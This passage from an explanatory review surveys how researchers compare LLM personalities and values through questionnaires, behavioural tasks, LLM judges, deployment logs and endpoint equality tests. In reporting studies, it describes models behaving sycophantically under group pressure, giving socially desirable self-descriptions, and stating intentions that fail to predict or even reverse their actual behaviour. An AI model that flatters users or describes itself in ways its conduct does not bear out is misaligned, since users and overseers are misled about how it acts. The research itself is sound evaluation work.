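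The study also tested models only in their default state. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of validity by varying the context, so the two results are compatible. Prompts to act very shy or very outgoing spread the trait levels widely, so the trait can outweigh a bias that dominates when the model has no assigned role. Even with such prompts, though, models' answers may not show the same structure as people's. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that answers across these prompts did not separate cleanly into five factors the way people's answers do.

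### What the bias might consist of

Meyer and colleagues found models on both sides of zero. Assistants learning to agree with whatever they are told would not explain this, because that would push every model in the same direction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports the same for yes-or-no questions, with some current models leaning strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. Its review of earlier work suggests that calibration can often remove such a leaning. The tester measures how a model answers a question with no content, then adjusts the model's other answers accordingly.

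Some of the measured bias may also be a response to the content of the items. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" are opposites for a person, but a model that denies having emotions could answer 1 to both without contradicting itself. The formulas would give it a trait level of 3 and a bias of −2, the same as if it had ignored the wording. This explanation does not work for lotteries, where the labels A and B mean nothing. The models' average bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30).

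Balanced keying also doesn't correct for socially desirable responding. A model that claims to be kind because that is an attractive answer will agree with the forward agreeableness items and disagree with the reverse ones, and the method will count the result as a trait. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that GPT-4 gave more socially desirable answers when a single prompt contained more questions. The shift was still 0.76 points when all the items were positively keyed, so a tendency to agree could not fully explain it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) addresses this bias by making the model choose between statements that are about equally desirable.

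Familiarity with the test may also produce false traits. According to *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), a model that has seen a questionnaire in training may reproduce the profile expected from the scientific literature. It could then answer forward and reverse items consistently because it has learned how the scale works. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may explain why bias was smaller on personality scales, which models have probably seen more often than risk measures. Low bias is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a believable trait score.

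The easiest precaution for a tester with an existing questionnaire is to calculate $\hat b$ and report it beside the trait score. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half the items, which would separate label preferences from the trait without rewording any items, but nobody had tested this when they wrote. Reversing the scale for every item does not help, because all the items are still keyed in the same direction.

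### A recognisable signature

In Meyer and colleagues' supplementary analyses, each model's bias was stable in direction and size, so it was not random error. It was most stable within a single questionnaire and less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks. A stable bias is still a pattern of behaviour and can distinguish systems.

Suppose the help desk answers 4 to every item in every run, and the tutor answers 2. Neither system's scores vary between runs, so the intraclass correlation is 1, and a classifier will tell the two apart every time. On a scale with only forward items, the help desk will appear more extraverted, more conscientious and more neurotic than the tutor, yet both have an estimated trait level of 3. Shao and colleagues identified nine models from their answers, which is good evidence that the models have distinct response patterns but does not by itself show that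 they differ in the traits named on the questionnaires.

Written text raises the same problem. The classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) could tell which model had written a text with up to 97 per cent accuracy, but it relied mainly on characteristic phrases and formatting, as Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, point out. They looked for differences that depend on content, using ratings of single words. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete, exciting or moral each word is, with five ratings per word. Their statistical model has the same form as the earlier one for deployments and prompts, with words in place of prompts:

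$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the part of word $i$'s rating that the models share, $\beta_j$ is model $j$'s general tendency to rate high or low, and $\iota_{ij}$ is model $j$'s own deviation on that word. The $\iota$ term accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34.0 per cent for association with a gender. A model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from other models' deviations.

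These results show that models can differ in more than a constant leaning. But $\beta_j$ captures only a constant shift, so a model that uses the ends of the scale more than the others will also seem to have its own view of each word. The scale for excitement ran from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, and a model that mixed up the direction would seem to differ greatly from the others. This scale had the second-largest $\iota$ share, at 22.6 per cent. Even genuine differences of this kind form a distinctive pattern across thousands of words, and do not place a model high or low on any one trait. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these patterns predict behaviour elsewhere, and behavioural tests are needed to show whether questionnaire scores do.

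### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

If questionnaires measured separate traits in models, a model's score on one would often be a poor predictor of its score on another. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, tested this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, emotion, values and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 45 scores that captured the most variation. This first component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation, and the second for 12.0 per cent. Of the 45 scores, 32 had a correlation with the first component stronger than 0.5, whether positive or negative.

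Models from the same company could be far apart on it. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest position, at −10.3, while GPT-5.4 was at 1.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at −7.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 5.5.

Plisiecki and colleagues gave the models the items under three different prompts. The first did not specify who the respondent was, and produced the results above. In the second, they told the model to answer as itself, using whatever in its own functioning came closest to the human experience in the item. A dominant component appeared again and accounted for 41.3 per cent, but the order of the models was less stable. On a related score, the rank correlation between the two framings was only 0.48.

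When the third prompt told the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between their answers was about 61 per cent lower than when they were not told whom to answer for. This fits the researchers' view that the component partly reflects how readily a model attributes experiences to itself, though asking for a typical answer would probably reduce disagreement on many subjects.

To test that view, three psychology students rated 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to go with the high end of the component, and socially desirable items with the low end. The students' six ratings together explained only 22.1 per cent of the variation in how strongly items were linked to the component, so most of its meaning remains unknown.

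Response bias may be part of the remainder. Plisiecki and colleagues weighted the items by how the models' answers varied together, not by the official scoring keys, so balanced items would not necessarily cancel a bias. The items that went strongly with the low end may not rule out a general habit of agreeing, because seven of the ten strongest come from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, whose standard form runs from 1 for "very true" to 4 for "very false". If the models saw that version, those at the high end were agreeing with these items too.

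Single answers were fairly noisy because the models ran at a temperature of 1. When the same item appeared twice with an identical prompt, the two answers matched 70.5 per cent of the time. Averages were much steadier. Over 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires with the same answer scale, the models' average scores correlated at 0.92. The component is therefore unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but either the willingness to claim experiences or the habit of agreeing could produce it. Calculating $\hat b$ separately for items about inner life and items about other subjects, using the same 50 models, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

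## Comparisons based on behaviour and free text

A tester can give a system a task or a writing prompt and score the result, instead of asking the system to describe itself. The tester can also use these results to check whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour.

### Whether self-reports predict behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) reported that models could produce coherent personality profiles that failed to predict their choices in behavioural tasks. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the models or the tests were responsible. It points out that the Big Five are very broad traits, and that even in people the correlation between such a trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. Earlier studies had also put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so the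 model's questionnaire answers were not in its context during the task.

As an alternative, they used items based on the theory of planned behaviour. According to this theory, a person's attitude to an action, other people's expectations and a sense of control shape an intention, which leads to the action. The items name the exact behaviour, such as intending to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, whereas a Big Five item might be about being a cautious person in general. In people, stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

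Eleven models answered both kinds of questionnaire and took four behavioural tests:

- Risk-taking: a card game in which turning over more cards brings more gains but also a greater risk of loss.
- Sycophancy: a test based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a group's wrong answers put pressure on one person.
- Honesty: a two-stage test of how reliable the model's stated confidence is.
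- Implicit bias: a sorting test that detects stereotyped associations, in six domains.

For each model and task, the researchers correlated self-reports with behaviour over about 54 conditions. Each condition combined one of three temperatures, one of three random seeds, one of three system prompts and one of two opposed policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The researchers gave the questionnaire and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones. The last column of the table shows how well a model's behaviour under each condition matched between these two arrangements.

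| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one arrangement and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, even in the same conversation. On the first three tasks, the most predictive trait had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

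The behaviour-specific items did much better in a shared conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues describe the average correlation of 0.40 as comparable to human results, but it falls to 0.25 when implicit bias is included. They expected the negative correlation for implicit bias, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. The result is still a problem for deployers, because models tended to give more stereotyped responses in the conditions where they reported the strongest intention to avoid bias.

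Sycophancy is the clearest case of a questionnaire changing the behaviour it was supposed to predict. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not. For Qwen 235B, the correlation between the two sets of behaviour was −0.96, so the conditions that made it most compliant after the questionnaire made it least compliant without one. A behavioural test should therefore start from a fresh context.

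Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation when the conversations were separate. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 in the shared conversation to −0.14 in separate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was already −0.53 in the shared conversation.

These correlations all compare a model with itself under different settings. They show whether self-reports and behaviour move together when the prompt changes, but not whether a model whose self-reports are more cautious than those of other models also takes fewer risks. Someone choosing between deployments would want that second comparison, though with eleven models it could give only a rough answer.

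Kocielnik and colleagues gave each model 30 personas, which made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three-quarters of the model-task combinations. But the personas did not restore the link between self-report and behaviour in any model that had lost it, and on the honesty task the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. If a company gives its AI tutor a patient persona, the tutor may describe itself as patient on a questionnaire, but that answer may not show how it treats pupils.

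Another possible explanation for the gap is that human traits don't suit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, tested this by building a questionnaire from things that models do and giving it to 25 models. It had 240 direct statements and 60 scenarios, covering 12 candidate dimensions of behaviour. It still failed to predict behaviour, so replacing human traits with machine ones is not enough. The two studies are compatible if Kocielnik and colleagues' items were useful because they named the exact behaviour. An item that specific amounts to a question about the task itself, and a tester who already knows which task matters can usually run it.

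### Trait scores from free text

Most users judge a chatbot by the text it writes, and an LLM judge can score that text for traits. To rate the friendliness of replies from 1 to 10, the judge must apply the same standard every time. Choosing the friendlier of two replies to the same prompt is easier.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a toolkit for such comparisons. They use "personality" for any feature that distinguishes a model's replies and is not a capability, including formatting and tone. They gave six models 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena and paired each reply with GPT-4o's reply to the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which reply in each pair showed a given trait more, with "both" and "neither" also allowed as answers.

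Their score, called strength, multiplies the judge's agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) by the share of pairs in which it picked one reply. The order of the replies is random, so chance agreement is one half and the formula becomes very simple. If the model shows more of the trait in $W$ pairs, GPT-4o shows more in $L$, and there are $N$ pairs in total including ties,

$$\text{strength} = \left(2\,\frac{W}{W+L} - 1\right)\times\frac{W+L}{N} = \frac{W-L}{N}$$

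Random order also partly protects against position bias. A judge that always picked the first reply would give both models about the same number of wins, so the strength would be close to zero.

| Model, compared with GPT-4o | More verbose | More concise | More bold and italics | More personal pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | −0.42 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.68 | −0.39 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
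| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| Grok 4 | 0.61 | −0.41 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | −0.21 | 0.34 | −0.65 | −0.07 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.70 means that its reply was more verbose than GPT-4o's in 350 more pairs than the reverse. GPT-5 stood out for its short replies and plain formatting.

The first two columns ask about both ends of a trait, rather like forward- and reverse-keyed items, and this reveals inconsistencies in the judging. If the judge treated "verbose" and "concise" as exact opposites, each model's two scores would differ only in sign, but GPT-OSS-20B's are 0.20 and −0.02. The judge may have declared more ties on one question than the other, or it may have taken "concise" to mean saying things efficiently, which a long reply can also do.

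The same method can compare two versions of one model. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick to the public while an experimental version was being tested on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues no longer had access to the experimental version, so they sent the same prompts to the public version and compared its replies with the experimental ones that Chatbot Arena had published. The experimental version scored 0.97 for verbosity and 0.95 for enthusiasm relative to the public version. An auditor who suspects that a deployment has changed can do the same with saved replies if the old prompts and settings are known.

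Commercial testers have also begun to publish trait scores. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists AA-PersonalityBench, which measures how models communicate, not whether they are correct. It combines 30 judged traits into eight indexes and reports another 21 measured characteristics separately. The separation is useful because software can measure a characteristic such as answer length exactly, while a score for warmth depends on the judge. The dataset is private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the prompts but also prevents outsiders from checking how much the scores depend on those prompts.

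### Relative scales, judges and length

A strength score counts how often one reply exceeds the other and ignores by how much. Suppose the help desk's replies are longer than the tutor's by $\delta$ words on average, and the gap varies between prompts with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the gaps follow a bell curve and the judge always spots the longer reply,

$$\text{strength} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

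where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. An average gap of 20 words gives a strength of 0.16 if $\sigma$ is 100 words, but 0.95 if $\sigma$ is 10. An average gap of 200 words with a $\sigma$ of 100 also gives 0.95. As with *d*, a tiny but regular difference can therefore score as high as one that every user would notice, so testers should report the gap in words as well.

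The scores also depend on the reference model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.1 have almost identical verbosity scores, but both scores are relative to GPT-4o. In a direct comparison, one model might give slightly longer replies on nearly every prompt. A tester who wants to know how two deployments differ should compare their replies directly.

Findeis and colleagues report that their LLM judge agreed strongly with human ratings, but one of the researchers made those ratings. The result shows that the judge can apply the definitions as their author intended, but ordinary users might still disagree with it. A judge may also favour models from its own family. This bias probably matters little when the judge is counting bold text, but more when it is deciding which reply is more honest.

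Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of business documents that uses panels of three judges from three companies, intended to reduce this kind of bias. Only one judge decides each comparison, so the panel spreads bias across companies, but the other judges cannot outvote a biased one. In a test of videos that models create from code, the company uses Gemini 4 Argon as the only judge, even though it is also one of the models under test.

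Length can affect almost any judged trait, because a long reply has more room for reassurance, examples and caveats. It also affects preferences. Findeis and colleagues measured how closely the choices of human and AI judges matched the more verbose reply in a set of 10,000 conversations. The strength of the match was 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo, slightly higher than for non-experts (0.37 in both samples) and clearly higher than for experts (0.30 and 0.32 in two samples).

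Some tests correct for length with a fixed penalty. In Artificial Analysis's version of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, a reply loses 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gains the same amount for every 500 below. A fixed penalty makes less sense for personality, because writing at length may be part of the behaviour. A tester can instead compare only replies of similar length. If the experimental Llama 4 Maverick still seemed more enthusiastic than the public version in that comparison, its long replies would not fully explain its enthusiasm.

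Findeis and colleagues report their main results without error intervals, but the formula gives a rough one. With 500 pairs, the standard error of a strength score is at most $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. Chance could easily explain Claude Sonnet 4's scores of 0.07 and −0.07, but not GPT-5's −0.65. This calculation treats the prompts as a random sample and ignores any bias in the judge.

A published interval may leave out even more sources of variation. In Artificial Analysis' video test, each model produces one video per brief, and the intervals reflect only which comparisons the company happened to sample, not variation between briefs or repeated runs. More judgments of the same videos would not measure that variation. For the same reason, a trait test with one reply per prompt needs new replies rather than more ratings of the existing ones.

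### Recognising a model from its prose

A classifier can detect differences that nobody has thought to name. The classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* relied mainly on characteristic phrases and formatting, but these cannot fully explain its accuracy. Findeis and colleagues report that it could often identify the source equally well after another model had rephrased or translated the text.

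Rephrasing a reply replaces its words and typical openings, but usually keeps its points, their order, the examples and the amount of detail. For example, when a customer asks why a parcel is late, a help-desk system might always start with the refund policy and a tutoring system with possible causes. A paraphrase will still show that difference. These habits are closer to behaviour than frequent use of one adjective, but they can still be very minor.

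High accuracy does not require any large difference, because a classifier can combine many small ones. Suppose two systems differ by an effect size of $d$ on each of $k$ independent cues, such as the frequency of particular words. If the cues follow a bell curve, the best possible accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{k}}{2}\right)$$

If two systems differ by $d = 0.2$ on each cue, which psychologists would call a small difference, a classifier using one cue can tell them apart with 54 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rises to 84 per cent with 100 independent cues and 98 per cent with 400. Real cues overlap, so a classifier would need more of them, but a page of text contains a great many. Two systems can therefore be told apart almost perfectly even though no single difference would matter to a user.

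A tester can find out what the classifier relies on by removing information in steps: first stripping the formatting, then having one model rewrite every reply to a similar length, and finally reducing each reply to the decision it contains, such as whether it grants the refund. After each step, the tester retrains the classifier and tests it on replies to prompts it has not seen. If its accuracy drops to chance once only the decisions are left, the systems differ in how they write, but the test has found no difference in what they decide.

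### Prompts that set two values against each other

Testers learn more from an assistant's decisions when there is no single approved answer. A value-conflict prompt describes a situation in which two reasonable aims cannot both be fully met. For example, a discouraged pupil shows an AI tutor a poor essay and asks whether it is good. The tutor can put honesty or encouragement first, and the tester can estimate how often it does each over many such prompts. Asking separately whether honesty and encouragement matter would reveal less, because nearly every assistant would agree that both do.

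*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compares models' responses to generated scenarios that bring legitimate principles from model specifications into conflict. These specifications are the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The paper reports that models from different developers prioritise different values. Some of these differences may come from gaps in the specifications. If a specification doesn't rank honesty against encouragement, two models that both follow it can still give opposite answers.

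The choice of scenarios strongly affects how similar two models appear. If they make the same choice in 95 of 100 scenarios and the tester studies only the other five, they will appear to disagree every time. Scenarios selected for disagreement are good for finding where models differ, but to estimate how often they differ, testers need to choose scenarios without looking at the answers.

Each conflict, like a questionnaire item, needs several wordings and several runs, because a model may put encouragement first for a pupil who writes "please be kind" but honesty first without that phrase. The tester should also record replies that avoid the choice, such as those that praise the effort and list the faults. An LLM judge that has to name a winning value will record such a compromise as a preference, and a small change in the judge's instructions may reverse which value it names.

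### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that a model tends to repeat itself on open-ended questions, and that different models often give strikingly similar answers. These questions have no correct answer, so models with distinct personalities might be expected to answer them differently.

Tom's Guide's *12 AI models were asked what they really think about humans* describes a small, informal test in which the website ModelCompare asked 12 current models three times each for their most controversial opinion about humans. Of the 35 responses collected, 29 made essentially the same point, that people care more about belonging to a group than about the truth. The wording varied a good deal. Grok 4.7 wrote that humans "would rather be wrong together than right alone", while GPT-6.1 Sol wrote that intelligence helps people make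 better excuses.

The differences between models could have come from chance alone. The point appeared in 29 of 35 responses, or 83 per cent. If every model had that same chance of making it each time, about seven of the twelve would be expected to make it in all three responses (12 × 0.83³). Seven did, and the other five made it at least once. Claude Opus 5.5 once answered that people are kinder than they think, but it gave the common answer in its other two responses, so this exception may also be ordinary variation between runs. One question and three runs per model were too few to detect moderate differences.

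*Same Voice, Different Lab*, a broader comparison, also found more agreement than difference. It used Elo ratings, as in chess, to compare 144 traits in nine leading models. The models had largely converged on the same assistant-like traits, such as being structured, systematic and precise. They differed mainly in traits with middling ratings, such as being poetic or playful.

Part of that pattern may come from the rating scale. If a trait wins nearly every contest in all nine models, its rating has little room to differ between them. Rating traits against one another also measures their relative strength within a model, not their overall strength. Two models could rank all 144 traits in the same order even if one showed every trait more strongly.

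Shared habits make AI text fairly easy to tell from human writing. In the Mainz study, people and chatbots wrote about their interests, their hopes and their reactions to stress. Mediafax reports that ten human raters correctly judged whether a text came from a person or an AI 83 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for six chatbots. The human raters often recognised AI texts by their length, stiff phrasing and overly technical language. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots halten sich für besonders stabil*, people also rated the chatbots more favourably than themselves on all five traits, with the largest gap in emotional stability. These ratings of free text match the favourable profile from the questionnaires. But the texts, like the questionnaires, were self-descriptions, so they do not show how a chatbot behaves in practice, such as whether it stays calm when a customer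 insults it.

Whether two systems seem alike therefore depends heavily on what the tester asks and which part of the answer the tester compares. Most models may have learned the same popular answer to a request for a controversial opinion, while a value conflict may have been written to divide them. The help desk and the tutor could be easy to tell apart by their phrasing, agree on nearly every refund and still disagree about whether to tell a customer that a complaint is unreasonable. How much that disagreement matters depends on how often real customers raise such complaints, which researchers cannot learn from a test they wrote themselves.

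## Evidence from systems in public use

Companies that run chatbots hold records of what people ask and how the system replies. These records include situations that testers would not think of and show how common each one is. But users choose both the question and the model, so two systems in public use rarely get the same questions.

### Values in Claude's conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) developed a way to analyse such records for Anthropic's Claude models. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. A Claude model then labelled the values in each reply, meaning any considerations about what is good or important that seemed to shape it. If a user complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests asking for different duties, the label might be "personal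 agency". This produced 3,307 values, most of them rare.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, uses that list to compare three models in 20 languages. The researchers first grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339. They then sampled 309,815 conversations on subjective tasks, about 5,000 for each combination of model and language. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the labelling. It marked each of the 339 values as present or absent, and also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The researchers controlled statistically for those last three, and reduced the 339 labels to four axes according to which values tend to appear together:

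- Deference or caution: accommodating what the user wants, or guarding against risk and harm.
- Warmth or rigour: encouraging the user, or stressing accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candour or execution: being open about uncertainty, or giving a polished, confident answer.

A model's position on an axis is the average over its conversations, in standard deviations from the average of all conversations.

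| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | 0.14 deference | 0.09 deference | 0.24 caution |
| Warmth or rigour | 0.17 warmth | 0.10 rigour | about 0.07 rigour (inferred) |
| Depth or brevity | 0.14 brevity | 0.08 brevity | 0.23 depth |

On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leaned towards candour and Opus 4.6 towards execution. The three models contributed equally to the sample, so their positions on each axis should add up to about zero, and the inferred figure relies on this. That figure suggests that Opus 4.6 leaned slightly further towards rigour than Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's text names Opus 4.7 as the most rigorous of the three.

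These differences are small compared with the variation between conversations. The widest gap in the table is 0.38 standard deviations, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution. If positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61 per cent of the time. The choice of model accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation on that axis. But the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With about 103,000 conversations per model, the standard error of each position would be roughly 0.003 if the conversations were independent.

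In the table, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ by 0.33 on the first axis and 0.31 on the third, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by only about 0.05 on each. Upgrading within a product line may therefore change a chatbot's manner more than switching to a different line.

Language also made a difference, mostly on the second and fourth axes. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. Because all 20 languages count equally, English makes up only a twentieth of the sample, so a model's published profile differs from what its typical user sees.

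### What the four axes leave out

The four axes capture about 15 per cent of the variation that remains after the controls, compared with about 1.2 per cent if the 339 labels were unrelated and equally variable. But because the axes don't capture most of the variation in expressed values, two models could match on all four and still differ in, say, how often they bring up fairness or tradition.

Some of the axes do not pair true opposites. The Decoder reports that more deference tended to come with less caution, and more warmth with less rigour, but that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution. A position near the middle of either of the last two axes may mean that a reply showed both groups of values or neither.

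The usual doubts about LLM judges apply to these labels, and a further problem is that a Claude model was labelling Claude's replies. In the language comparison, the main risk is that the labeller labels a language's ordinary politeness as warmth. Anthropic tested this by translating 800 conversations into eight languages, so any change in the labels had to come from the translation or the labeller. According to The Decoder, the company still does not rule out some language bias. Anthropic also notes that the profiles match the impressions of its staff and users. This is mild support at best, because those impressions include Anthropic's own descriptions of the models.

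### When users choose the model

Differences between users can look like differences between models. Suppose a company runs two identical deployments, and a counselling charity links to one while a bank links to the other. Both respond to each kind of request in the same way, but they receive different requests.

| Kind of request | Warm replies, either deployment | Share of A's requests | Share of B's requests |
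|---|---|---|---|
| Acute distress | 95% | 40% | 5% |
| Everyday worries | 65% | 20% | 10% |
| Practical questions | 20% | 40% | 85% |

The overall rate of warm replies for deployment $d$ is

$$\bar{y}_d = \sum_g w_{dg}\, r_{dg}$$

where $w_{dg}$ is the share of its requests that are of kind $g$, and $r_{dg}$ is its rate of warm replies to them. This gives 59 per cent for A and 28 per cent for B, although the two are the same system.

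An analyst can correct for this by comparing the rates within each kind of request, or by averaging those rates with the same weights for both deployments. Either method works only if the categories are fine enough. If all emotional advice is in one category, A's replies there might be warm 85 per cent of the time and B's 75 per cent only because more of A's users are in acute distress. The correction would leave that ten-point difference in place, even though it comes entirely from the users.

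Anthropic's controls for task, topic and user values only partly correct for differences between the models' users. People who want encouragement may prefer Sonnet 4.6 and write to it in a friendlier tone, even when the recorded task and topic are the same. Sampling equal numbers of conversations from each model doesn't help, because each model still has its own users. The recorded values may also miss a lot. In the 2025 study, the labeller recorded only values that users stated explicitly, and found none in 54.9 per cent of conversations.

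In the 2025 study, Claude 3 Opus seemed much more willing than the Sonnet models both to support users' values strongly and to resist them strongly. But its users also brought different work, with academic papers making up 17.2 per cent of its tasks and creative writing 15.3 per cent. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within two matched kinds of task. The first column of figures below comes from a general sample in which 91 per cent of conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

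| Share of conversations | Mostly 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support, all tasks | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong support, software | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Strong resistance, all tasks | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

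Across all tasks, Opus resisted users three to four times as often as the other models, but it resisted them less often in both matched tasks. Its extra resistance must have come from other kinds of task, and these figures can't show whether the model or the requests caused it. Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remained more "values-laden" when they controlled for the task. The results for support in creative writing fit that conclusion, as does Opus's more frequent expression of its most common values in software conversations, but the results for resistance do not.

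A company can eliminate selection effects by assigning users to models at random. An analyst who cannot do this can send the same saved opening messages to both models. Later messages are unsuitable because they depend on the replies the user received.

### Testing whether two endpoints match

Auditors take the second approach when they check public endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests for a named model. Many companies host the same open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but endpoints with the same model name may behave differently. One host may have fine-tuned the model, added a hidden watermark to its text, or quantised it, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory and money. A 4-bit weight, for example, can take only 16 values, compared with about 65,000 for a 16-bit weight.

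*Model Equality Testing* set out the standard check in 2024, a two-sample test of whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution.

1. *Draw outputs from both systems.* The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage. With ten replies per prompt at temperature 1, this gives 250 replies from the reference model and 250 from the endpoint.
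2. *Compute a kernel distance.* A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two replies. The one that worked best counts matching tokens, position by position. The auditor averages it over pairs of reference replies ($\bar{k}_{PP}$), pairs of endpoint replies ($\bar{k}_{QQ}$) and mixed pairs ($\bar{k}_{PQ}$), always for the same prompt, and combines the three to estimate the maximum mean discrepancy:

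$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

3. *Shuffle the labels.* The auditor pools the replies, splits them at random into two new groups of 250, and computes the distance again, perhaps 1,000 times.
4. *Compare.* The p-value is the share of shuffled distances at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the average similarities are 0.30 within the reference, 0.36 within the endpoint and 0.29 between them. The distance is 0.30 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.08. If three of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.08, the p-value is 0.003, and the auditor concludes that the endpoint is not serving the reference distribution. Unlike a distance between trait profiles, this estimate averages zero when the two systems are identical, because it compares similarity between the systems with similarity within each one.

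In simulations with known alterations, the test's median detection rate (its statistical power) was 77.4 per cent at ten replies per prompt. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, the researchers audited 31 endpoints for four Llama models, for less than a dollar per test. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at both precisions and flagged the 11 that differed from both. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

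A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Together AI was one of two hosts that disclosed changes that could affect outputs. It mentioned quantisation, yet its endpoints passed every test. (One of the researchers co-founded the company, as disclosed in the paper.) The result also depends on the prompts. For example, Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on coding problems and general instructions.

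The later test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the auditor draws about 100 replies from a trusted local copy and works out where the endpoint's reply ranks among them under that copy's probabilities. If the two models match, the ranks spread evenly. The rank-based study also considers a host that uses a 4-bit version of the model for only some requests, which a few spot checks could easily miss. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for relays, which are resellers that pass requests on to someone else's model.

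### Silent updates

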